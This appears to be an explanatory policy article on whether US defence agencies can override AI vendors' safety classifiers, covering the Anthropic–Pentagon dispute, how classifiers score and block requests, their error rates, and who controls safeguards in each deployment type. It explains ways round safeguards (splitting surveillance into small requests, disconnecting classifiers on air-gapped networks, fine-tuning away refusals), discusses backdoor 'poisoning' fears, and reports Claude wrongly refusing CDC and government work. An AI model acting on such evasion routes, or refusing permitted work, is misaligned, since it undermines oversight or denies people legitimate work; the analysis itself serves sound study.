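# Can a government customer override an AI vendor's safety classifiers when its use is lawful?

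## The question and the terms it depends on

AI vendors, the companies that develop language models and supply them to governments directly or through contractors, usually limit how the models can be used. Some limits are contract terms. Others are in the software, where the model declines a request or a filter blocks it before it reaches the model. Since late 2025, the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense took in September 2025, also called "the Pentagon") has pressed its vendors to give up the written limits and accept "any lawful use", a contract term that lets the government use a model for every purpose the law permits. A vendor can sign that term and leave its filters running, so the filters may block requests that the contract permits.

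In a hypothetical case, a defence agency has bought the browsing histories and card payment records of a few hundred thousand Americans from a data broker. An analyst asks a language model to work out who in the data knows whom, and which of them share certain political contacts. The agency's lawyers have approved the request. On the vendor's servers, a second, smaller model scores the request as probable mass domestic surveillance, and the analyst gets a refusal.

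The lawyers' approval is not far-fetched. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of that blog, reaches much the same view of the law: an agency can analyse bought data more or less as it likes, the main exception being certain phone location records. (That is why the analyst's file has none.)

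Real disputes have come close to this case. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement who wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic was applying its written policy, and the article doesn't mention a filter. Albergotti contrasted this with ordinary software, writing that an agency with Microsoft Office doesn't have to worry about whether it is using Excel to count weapons or pencils.

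In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the episode in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War and other agencies. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's mission, and the court saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. The analyst's case is harder because the vendor means to block the request.

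In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, asked which provision controls when a vendor's safeguards block something that "any lawful use" would permit, and called the tension unresolved.

### Four senses of "override"

Overriding a safeguard means switching it off, requiring the vendor to change it, or penalising the vendor for keeping it. These are different powers, so the question of whether an agency can override a block needs a separate answer for each.

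Whether a customer can technically switch off a safeguard depends on who controls the servers it runs on, not on what the contract permits. In the analyst's case, the agency can't switch off the filter because it runs on the vendor's servers, which the agency can't access. If the same filter ran on the agency's own servers, the agency's engineers could stop sending requests through it.

An agency without access to the filter can still ask the vendor to change it, but whether the vendor must agree depends on the contract. A contract might list what the filters may block, give the agency a say over each new version, or leave these decisions to the vendor. When OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal in February 2026, Astral Codex Ten listed questions outsiders should ask, including what happens if the two sides disagree over which version of the safeguards is appropriate, and whether the Pentagon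 has any recourse if it thinks the safeguards make the model worse at lawful work.

Whether a vendor breaches the contract merely by blocking a lawful use depends on how "any lawful use" is read. On the narrow reading, the clause is a permission, so an analyst violates no term by making the request. On the wide reading, the vendor also promises not to build a product that obstructs lawful use. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, reports that the department and Anthropic fought so hard over wording because of something like the wide reading. On that view, a vendor that had signed the clause could not legally design its safeguards to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. He adds that the view may be mistaken. Even if it is correct, the filter keeps blocking until somebody changes it, and until then the government has only a legal claim.

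Finally, the government has powers outside the contract. Can it use them to compel a vendor that refuses to change its filter, or to exclude that vendor from government work? A vendor might have complete control of its filter, have no duty to change it, breach no contract by running it, and still lose its government business because of it.

All of this assumes that the analyst's request really is lawful. In practice, "lawful" at the time of use means that the agency's own lawyers think the request is legal, and the vendor may disagree.

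### The safeguards and where they run

A usage policy is the written part of a vendor's limits on what a customer may do with the model, and it does not block any use by itself. By January 2026, the policy covering the Department of War's use of Claude was looser than Anthropic's commercial policy. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Uses like these, which a vendor says it will not allow, are often called red lines. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the policy was a purely contractual limit. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the department used the model.

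A trained refusal is a model's tendency to decline certain requests. The vendor trains this tendency into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so it remains wherever the model runs, including on machines the vendor will never see. The vendor also can't patch it remotely. According to the same court order, Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like conventional software and has to train a new model to replace the old one.

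A monitoring classifier is a separate model that scores requests or answers for signs of a prohibited use. Depending on the system, it may then keep a record, flag the request for human review, or block it. Commercial Claude has real-time safeguards that can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users and the subject of the best-known dispute over military AI safeguards, has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block requests or otherwise affect the model's behaviour. In March 2026 thezvi described Claude Gov's classifiers as able to refuse requests, but this paragraph follows the court's later account, which is more reliable because it rests on facts that neither side disputed.

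"Safety stack" means the technical safeguards around a deployed model: trained refusals, classifiers, filters and monitoring, but not the usage policy. The phrase became familiar through OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), in which the company contrasts its own stack with other labs' reliance on usage policies.

Who can access these safeguards depends on where the model runs. In a vendor-run cloud, the vendor operates the model and its safeguards on servers that the customer reaches over a network. OpenAI describes its classified deployment this way, with classifiers that the company runs and updates. An air-gapped deployment runs on a network cut off from outside systems, so the vendor can deliver a model but can't access it afterwards. An edge deployment puts the model on the device that uses it, such as a drone or a vehicle.

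A model that runs in the cloud may still be outside the vendor's control, because someone else may run the cloud. The department used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and third-party cloud providers tested each model before it went into operation. The District Court found that once a model was in place, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic therefore had about as little control over the model's safeguards as it would have had if the system were air-gapped.

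### The dispute up to February 27, 2026

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Department of War has used Claude Gov since March 2025. In July 2025 the department made awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, states that the aim is to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

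The contracts were not public until a freedom of information lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of records, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes agreements to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", with later amendments that expanded the work. Tillipman identifies Anthropic's award as a two-year prototype "other transaction" agreement. Such agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts, and outside the statute that normally governs contract disputes, so the parties follow whatever dispute procedure they wrote into the agreement. Because so much of the text is secret, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether either party breached it.

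The department's dispute with Anthropic began in fall 2025, according to the District Court's order. During talks about a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, which covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

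Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models aren't reliable enough to run them. On surveillance, he wrote that where AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do. Anthropic was therefore openly asking for a limit that would rule out some lawful uses, and a promise to obey the law could not have satisfied the company.

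Talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon reportedly stalled over purchased data about Americans. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* reports that Anthropic asked for an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including location, browsing and financial data from brokers, and that the Pentagon refused. thezvi, drawing partly on private sources, identifies the same sticking point. The department held that existing law gave enough protection. Its negotiator, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael, wrote on X that the department does no unlawful domestic surveillance, with or without AI.

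Michael also objected to how exceptions would work. According to his court declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Michael had earlier described this as Anthropic demanding an approval role in operational decisions. The court treated it as an offer to relax the usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond that policy.

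On January 9, 2026, while these talks were under way, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), set a deadline of 180 days, which passed in early July. Tillipman traces the whole conflict to this memorandum, but according to the court's chronology, the department had made the same demand of Anthropic months earlier.

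The sentence just before that order, which matters more for classifiers, requires the department to use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical guardrails and refusals as well as contract terms. That reading fits the memorandum's general attitude, since the department must also accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But the text mentions only usage policies, which are documents. A vendor that signed the new clause and kept its classifiers could argue that it had complied with the memorandum's wording, if not with Hegseth's intent.

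Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on February 24. By Heck's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also told them that the department had other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on national security grounds. Hegseth warned that the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26 and pointed out that the department was contradicting itself by threatening to treat the company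 as a security risk and Claude as indispensable.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and other agencies that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on X. Anthropic has since defeated one formal designation in the California court and lost its challenge to another in the D.C. Circuit (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported in November that the government was opposing a rehearing.

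OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day, February 27. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and, by its own account, kept full discretion over its safety stack. The following night, a questioner on X asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether he was worried about a later dispute with the Pentagon over what is legal. "Yes, I am," Altman answered, according to Axios. He added that OpenAI would take on that fight if it had to, and that the deal exposed the company to some risk.

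## How a monitoring classifier works and what it can tell about legality

When the analyst in the hypothetical case submits the request, the monitoring classifier gives it a score that estimates how likely it is to belong to a category the vendor prohibits. If the score is below a threshold the vendor set in advance, the analyst gets an answer and has no reason to notice the classifier.

If the score is above the threshold, the system records, flags or blocks the request, depending on how the vendor has configured it. A human reviewer may look at a flagged exchange hours after the analyst got the answer. Another model may still answer a blocked request. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, a less capable model answers biology requests that trigger the classifier, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

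The answer is checked in similar steps, because a harmless-looking question can lead to an answer in a prohibited category. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic screens for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. While the model writes, a tiny classifier called a linear probe scores every exchange. The probe uses numbers the model has already computed while processing the text, so it adds almost no computation. The system averages the probe's output over neighbouring words so that one odd word can't trigger a block. If the averaged score passes a first threshold, a more accurate classifier, a small language model, also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55%, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

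According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its system can also stop sending an answer to the user partway through if the model's internal activity suggests that harmful content is coming. A separate check then decides whether the content is harmful, and the answer either resumes or ends there.

The effect of a pause can depend on how the customer connects. OpenAI runs another monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when this monitor pauses a task, people using the company's own apps may be able to review the action and continue, but software connected through the programming interface (API) just stops. That would include any tools an agency had built on the API.

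### Who sets the categories and thresholds

The vendor normally sets both. The categories start as written rules, which Anthropic calls the classifier's "constitution". The company produces training examples based on these rules and trains the classifier on them. In a post about Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories: prohibited uses such as developing malware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign use. Dual-use work is useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. It calls this band of requests the "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

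Choosing a threshold means deciding which mistakes matter most. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold that minimized a weighted total of errors for a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question. They reasoned that ordinary users should almost never be blocked, but that occasionally blocking a security question is acceptable. That seems sensible for a consumer product, but a defence agency would probably want different weights because much of its everyday work resembles what the filter is meant to detect.

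A vendor can move a threshold by changing a number. Changing a category takes weeks, because the vendor has to retrain the classifier. In June 2026, after the US government learned of a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic worked with officials to train a new classifier in about two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more coding requests that were harmless. Anthropic also loosened its biology classifier, which had blocked almost all biology queries when Fable 5 launched. It spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, consulting experts and retraining the classifier, and in its tests the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

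Neither update required a new version of Fable 5 itself. A trained refusal normally changes only when the vendor replaces the whole model. GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to apply a stricter refusal boundary to accounts flagged as high risk, so the vendor can tighten its refusals for one account without retraining anything.

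Because the classifier is separate from the model, it is also easy to switch off, though doing so doesn't remove refusals trained into the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a single configuration flag, meant only for internal use, disabled both blocking and logging from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers.

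### How often classifiers get it wrong

A classifier can miss a prohibited request or flag a permitted one. The laboratories have published figures for both errors, but their testing methods differ too much for the results to be ranked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports the oldest figures here, from tests of an earlier version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers on chemistry exam questions.

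| Source | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharma and colleagues | False alarms on general chemistry questions | 1.5% |
| Sharma and colleagues | False alarms on much harder chemistry questions | 26.1% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | All real traffic flagged, December 2025 | 0.05% |
| Kramár and colleagues | False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% |
| Kramár and colleagues | False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% (single requests), 11.5% (conversations) |
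| Kramár and colleagues | Missed requests for help with cyberattacks | 8.6% (single requests), 26.3% (conversations) |
| OpenAI | Missed high-risk biology cases | 5.2% |
| OpenAI | Missed high-risk cybersecurity cases | 19.4% |

The 0.05% figure is the closest to everyday use. It comes from a "shadow deployment", in which Anthropic ran the new system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting the scores affect what users got. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the combined score exceeded the blocking threshold for 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. The earlier system had refused 0.38%. These rates include correct flags, but real requests for weapons help are so rare that nearly all the flags were probably false alarms.

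OpenAI's miss rates look worse partly because the company made the test hard. It mixed borderline cases from real traffic with examples from its investigators and synthetic examples, so the rates don't measure how much the system misses in ordinary traffic.

False alarms are far more common for specialists. The older Anthropic classifiers flagged about one in four of the harder chemistry questions, even though all of the questions were legitimate. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms while stopping as many attacks, so false alarms should become somewhat less common as classifiers improve.

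A vendor can also reduce false alarms by changing its rules. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false alarms, partly because Anthropic now permits using the model to find software vulnerabilities.

All these figures concern weapons, biology or cyberattacks. A classifier for mass surveillance would probably do worse, because the prohibited requests look like ordinary data work, such as matching names, merging tables and summarising records.

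### Most alerts will be false

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alerts when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose an agency's staff send 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 20 are for a prohibited use. If the classifier flags 95% of prohibited requests and 0.1% of the others, it will flag 19 requests correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Only about 1.9% of its alerts will be correct.

In general, if p is the share of requests that are prohibited, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

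pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Because p is only 0.00002, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Perfect detection would add one correct alert a day. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would leave about 519 alerts, of which 3.7% would be correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the classifier could raise only about one false alarm per 53,000 permitted requests.

If the system blocks automatically, about 1,000 permitted requests out of a million fail every day. These false alarms cluster in the offices whose permitted work resembles the prohibited kind, so they are more disruptive than they would be if spread evenly. At the 6.7% rate that Kramár and colleagues measured on harmless security questions, a cyber defence team sending 1,000 such requests a day would have about 67 of them blocked. That team could stop using the tool even if the average false alarm rate across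 the agency was very low.

Human review avoids wrongful blocks if the answers go out before the review, but then the reviewer can't prevent anything. Holding the answers for review would delay about 1,000 permitted requests a day. At five minutes an alert, 1,019 alerts take 85 hours, or the full working day of about eleven people. On a classified network, these reviewers would need security clearances and permission to see the material in the prompts. Few vendors could easily staff that, and the agency might not want the vendor's employees reading its prompts.

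Reviewers can do better by looking at accounts instead of single alerts, since 30 alerts from one user mean much more than 30 from different users. OpenAI gives accounts that pass certain risk thresholds a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one. This kind of review depends on knowing which user sent each request. Businesses that use OpenAI's API for many end users can attach an identifier for each of them. If an agency sent all its traffic through one connection without identifiers, a thousand alerts a day would all appear to come from one user.

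### Why the text doesn't settle legality

In all these figures, a false alarm is a flagged request that the vendor's own rules allow, whether or not the request is lawful. The agency's lawyers approved the analyst's request, but the vendor meant to block requests like it, so flagging it counts as a correct detection, and even a perfectly accurate classifier would block it.

A classifier that receives only the text of a request cannot reliably block unlawful requests while allowing lawful ones, because legality can depend on who is asking, under what authority, about whom and with whose approval. If two analysts at the agency submit the same words with the same file, one for an approved investigation and the other to look up acquaintances, the classifier must give both requests the same score. Either analyst could add that the lawyers had approved the work, and the classifier would have no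 way to check.

Anthropic has run into this problem with its safeguards for Fable 5. The high-risk dual-use category includes penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. The company writes that legitimate and harmful work here differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It couldn't establish that reliably, so it planned to block the whole category until it had better access controls.

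On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5. Whether a request was legal now depended on the user's nationality, regardless of what the user asked. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 at the end of the month.

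In 2025, Claude wrongly refused public health prompts at the CDC, although Anthropic had no wish to block the work. The order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California attributes the refusals to the CDC's use of a model that Anthropic had not tailored to government, but does not specify whether a classifier or the model's own training produced them. In either case, the safeguards were set for the general public rather than for an agency like the CDC. Anthropic's fix relied on a judgment about the customer, taking account of the CDC's "mission and expertise". The government's lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against Anthropic, but the court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent.

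Vendors have since turned this kind of fix into standing programmes. Anthropic gives security professionals who pass its verification process "reduced blocking classifiers", and OpenAI has similar programmes for cybersecurity and biology. In each case the vendor separately checks who the customer is and what work they do, then loosens the filter for that account. OpenAI still monitors these accounts and blocks the highest-risk requests.

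An agency could ask for the same treatment, and for many uses that would probably be enough. But verification only establishes who the customer is. A verified agency can still break the law, and the same analyst might send both lawful and unlawful requests.

The agency could also attach a record of the legal approval to each request, which the system would check before answering. This would help guard against an employee acting alone. But whoever issues the approvals would then make the decision, and the software would only check that the paperwork exists. Using a more capable model as the classifier wouldn't remove this limit, because even a model that analyzed surveillance law very well might have no evidence of whether a particular official signed a particular form.

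Mass surveillance is also hard for a classifier to detect, because it depends on the number of people involved, and one request may show only one of them. Software that profiles a few hundred thousand people might send a separate request for each person, and each would look like a routine summary of somebody's records. Classifiers already do worse when the evidence is spread out. The Google probe missed 8.6% of single-message attack requests but 26.3% of those that built up over a conversation, even though a classifier can read a whole conversation at once.

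Vendors have also started to analyse several conversations together. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult exchanges about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and ran some of the tests with a safeguard that combines signals from several conversations. A similar safeguard might detect a surveillance programme, but the vendor would need to keep the requests, or at least their scores, and link them. This would give the vendor a partial record of what the agency was investigating, which an intelligence agency has obvious reasons to refuse.

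### What a classifier can enforce

A classifier can block a category of content even when the use is lawful. Anthropic's list of prohibited cybersecurity uses includes techniques for getting past security software and for copying data out of a network. The company acknowledges that defenders regularly use both, but it blocks them because the potential for harm is so high. Fable 5's classifiers should block this work even if a security team has the legal right to do it and a signed contract from the network's owner.

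A vendor could write a surveillance category in the same way, for example "building profiles of named individuals from bulk personal data". The filter would block the analyst's request whether or not the lawyers had approved it. It would also block some unobjectionable work, such as tracing fraud victims, and would miss any surveillance split into small enough requests.

Use in autonomous weapons is even harder to identify from the content of a request. A request to pick out vehicles in drone footage looks the same whether an officer reviews the result or the result automatically triggers a missile launch, so a classifier could only block all such requests or none.

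## Who can switch safeguards off in each kind of deployment

A safety classifier, however accurate, is useless if the customer can send requests around it. Whether a customer can do that depends mostly on who runs the servers. OpenAI runs the cloud that serves its models to the Department of War, while Anthropic's Claude Gov ran on contractors' platforms. An agency can also run a model itself on an air-gapped network or load one onto an edge device such as a drone.

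The table shows who normally controls what, though contracts can change some of these arrangements. The contractor column is modelled on Claude Gov. "Weights" means the copy in use, since the vendor always keeps its own.

| | Vendor-run cloud | Contractor's government cloud | Air-gapped network | Edge device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the weights? | Vendor | Contractor or its cloud provider | Agency | Whoever has the device |
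| Who runs the model? | Vendor | Contractor | Agency | The unit using the device |
| Who can read prompts and logs? | Vendor, within limits set by contract and security clearances | Contractor or agency, but not the vendor | Agency | The unit, or the agency once it collects the device |
| Who can update the classifier? | Vendor | Contractor or agency | Agency | Agency, by reloading the device |
| Who can cut off service against the agency's wishes? | Vendor | Contractor | Nobody | Nobody |

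The arrangement in the last row determines what a vendor can do if it believes the agency has broken the terms. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract in that case. Because it runs the servers, it could then turn the service off. Anthropic could also have ended a contract, but the copy of Claude on a contractor's platform would have kept running until the contractor or the department stopped it.

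A vendor with its own cloud can cut off all its customers within hours, so the government can also act through the vendor. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) calls the result a de facto global shutdown. If an agency had been running its own copy of either model on an isolated network, that copy would have kept working, whatever the law required, because Anthropic could not have reached it.

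A vendor-run cloud on a classified network still depends on the government's cooperation, because the vendor's staff need security clearances and permission to enter. OpenAI's arrangement relies on cleared employees. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its D.C. Circuit case, only the department could give cleared Anthropic engineers access to a deployed model, and the engineers would work under the department's oversight. If the department shut out OpenAI's staff, the classifiers would presumably keep running, but OpenAI might no longer be able to update them or read their output.

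### One flagged request in four places

Suppose the analyst asks a model to work out who knows whom in the purchased file of Americans' records, and the vendor's classifier flags such requests.

When the model runs in the vendor's cloud, the agency's engineers cannot switch off the classifier. If it scores an analyst's request above the threshold, the analyst gets a refusal and the vendor has a record of the request. The agency can then ask the vendor for an exemption, reword the request, or use another company's model. If the vendor thinks the agency is trying to evade the classifier, it can suspend the account.

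On a contractor's platform, a blocking classifier would produce the same refusal, but the people who could lift it work for the contractor, which may depend on the agency for much of its income. The contractor may also have made promises to the vendor, as Anthropic's platform partners had by agreeing to its usage policy. It might then have to break one of its two contracts, and the vendor might never find out which. If the platform has only a monitor like Claude Gov's, the analyst gets an answer and the system stores a risk score.

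On an air-gapped network, the agency's own staff run the classifier. If it blocks a request, an administrator can raise the threshold, exempt the user's office or disconnect the classifier. That might breach the contract, but the vendor would find out only if somebody told it or if the contract let it inspect the system. Updates are also slow, because the vendor has to deliver each new version and the agency has to install it, so even an agency that wants the classifier may be running an old version.

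In an edge deployment, a team in the field might have a portable server with a small model on it. The example is a little artificial on smaller devices, because nobody would load several hundred thousand people's records onto a drone. The server's designers may have left out the classifier, since screening each request with a second model takes memory and power. If they included it, whoever maintains the server can remove it, and the logs stay on the server until somebody collects them. The vendor could build in an expiry date, after which the model needs a new key to run, but an army would have good reason to refuse a model that might expire during a battle.

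In any of these deployments, the model might also refuse a request because of its training, even if no classifier blocks it. An agency that holds the weights could weaken those refusals with further training, which a cloud customer can't do. The agency would need skilled staff, computing power and usable access to the weights, which a vendor might encrypt. It might also need the vendor's permission under the contract.

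### How Claude Gov worked

Claude Gov is the best-documented model on contractors' platforms because Anthropic and the government argued in court about how much control the company had. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov's only real-time safeguard was a monitor that recorded risk scores but could not intervene.

If the analyst had sent the request to Claude Gov, the monitor might have recorded a high risk score that Anthropic couldn't see, but it would have done nothing else. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could not "operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems" once a model was in use. Even if a contractor had added a blocking classifier, Anthropic could not have adjusted it.

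The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic couldn't read the department's prompts, so the company would have learned of a breach only from someone who knew about it.

The court record contains one episode in which somebody at Anthropic asked about a particular operation. An unnamed executive commented on Claude's use in the operation to a company that supplied the department with operational software. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, described this as Anthropic questioning whether the use was proper. The administrative record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the work. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to it.

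Anthropic's influence over Claude Gov came before the model went into use. The company gave each new model to the department or one of its main contractors. The department and third-party cloud providers then tested its security and ran their own evaluations. They gave the model prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with baselines from other models and with human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations, but it responded to the department's feedback and requests.

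After approval, the model didn't learn from use, and Anthropic couldn't access it. Any replacement went through the same testing, so if the department's testers found that a new model refused lawful work, the department could ask Anthropic for changes or keep the old model.

Many of these facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it lacked control, but the department and its contractors operated the systems and were well placed to contradict the declaration if it was wrong. The government offered no evidence against it, and its lawyers relied on the description of the testing in their own argument.

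### The "kill switch" dispute

The Pentagon had at first taken a very different view, set out in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, 2026, and that the department used to justify designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the department had crossed its red lines. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He didn't explain how Anthropic would do either to a copy it couldn't access.

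Michael repeated the main claim in a declaration to the California court on March 17. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or even shut off the department's use of it, before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates.

Anthropic gave its fullest denial in its April brief to the D.C. Circuit. It said it had "no back door or remote kill switch", that its staff couldn't log into a department system to disable a running model, and that it couldn't push changes without the department's approval. It had also offered contract language disclaiming any veto over operations. The brief responded to another declaration by Michael, which still listed ways Anthropic could affect its models after delivery.

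By summary judgment in the California case, the government's lawyers were saying that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude by secretly building in unwanted behaviour before delivery. The District Court concluded that the government had conceded that its original fear was "entirely unfounded". The government also dropped the claim about real-time access in the D.C. Circuit, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

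The department also later denied that its decision had rested on any particular view of what Anthropic could do after deployment. According to MLex, Anthropic called this a "revisionist account" and argued that the decision was even more arbitrary if the department had known all along that the company had no access. The department's new position is hard to reconcile with the memo and Michael's first declaration, which were quite specific about interference during an operation.

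The fear of poisoning is harder to dismiss, because testers can observe only how a model responds to the prompts they try, and a saboteur could train it to misbehave on a rare prompt they would be unlikely to think of. But that risk exists with any vendor's model, and the District Court pointed out that many suppliers of defence software could also try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The department offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate, and it reported no wrongdoing from its own audit of Anthropic's existing technology. Anthropic added that a company planning sabotage would have accepted the department's terms and stayed in the supply chain.

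### What the vendor keeps without access

Refusals that a vendor trained into its model can obstruct government work even when the vendor can't access the model. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the record in the D.C. Circuit, Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. PJ Media is a conservative outlet and its article favours the Pentagon, but Anthropic itself acknowledges that commercial Claude may refuse to work with classified material.

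To reduce refusals, Anthropic trained Claude Gov differently. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint, which described Claude Gov as less prone to refuse work with classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic later resolved the refusals that the D.C. Circuit cited. Those refusals seem to have resembled the CDC's trouble with the commercial model. None of the subjects that PJ Media lists is one of Anthropic's two red lines.

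It is less clear whether Claude Gov's training also enforced the red lines. The District Court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. But the D.C. Circuit majority, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), wrote that by Anthropic's own admission "the company encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent certain tasks. The majority relied on this when it upheld the company's exclusion.

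These findings are compatible if training makes a model likely to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will. Claude Gov might have declined a request that openly asked for mass surveillance of Americans. It might equally have answered the analyst, who could describe the job as finding links between records. Anthropic could not see which happened, or correct the deployed model if it responded wrongly. A trained refusal can therefore block a lawful request even on a network the vendor has never accessed, but it can also fail to block the use the vendor most wants to prevent.

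Either side can stop an upgrade, because the vendor can decline to supply the next model and the customer can decline to install it. But a vendor without access to the customer's systems can't recall the model already in use.

If a vendor withholds its next model, the pressure on the customer builds slowly, because the old copy would keep working but fall behind newer models over the following months. Whether that hurts the agency depends on what else it can buy. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 1, 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. These alternatives gave the Pentagon less reason to give way over a future version of Claude. Replacing a model still takes work, as the six-month phase-out of Claude suggests.

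### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

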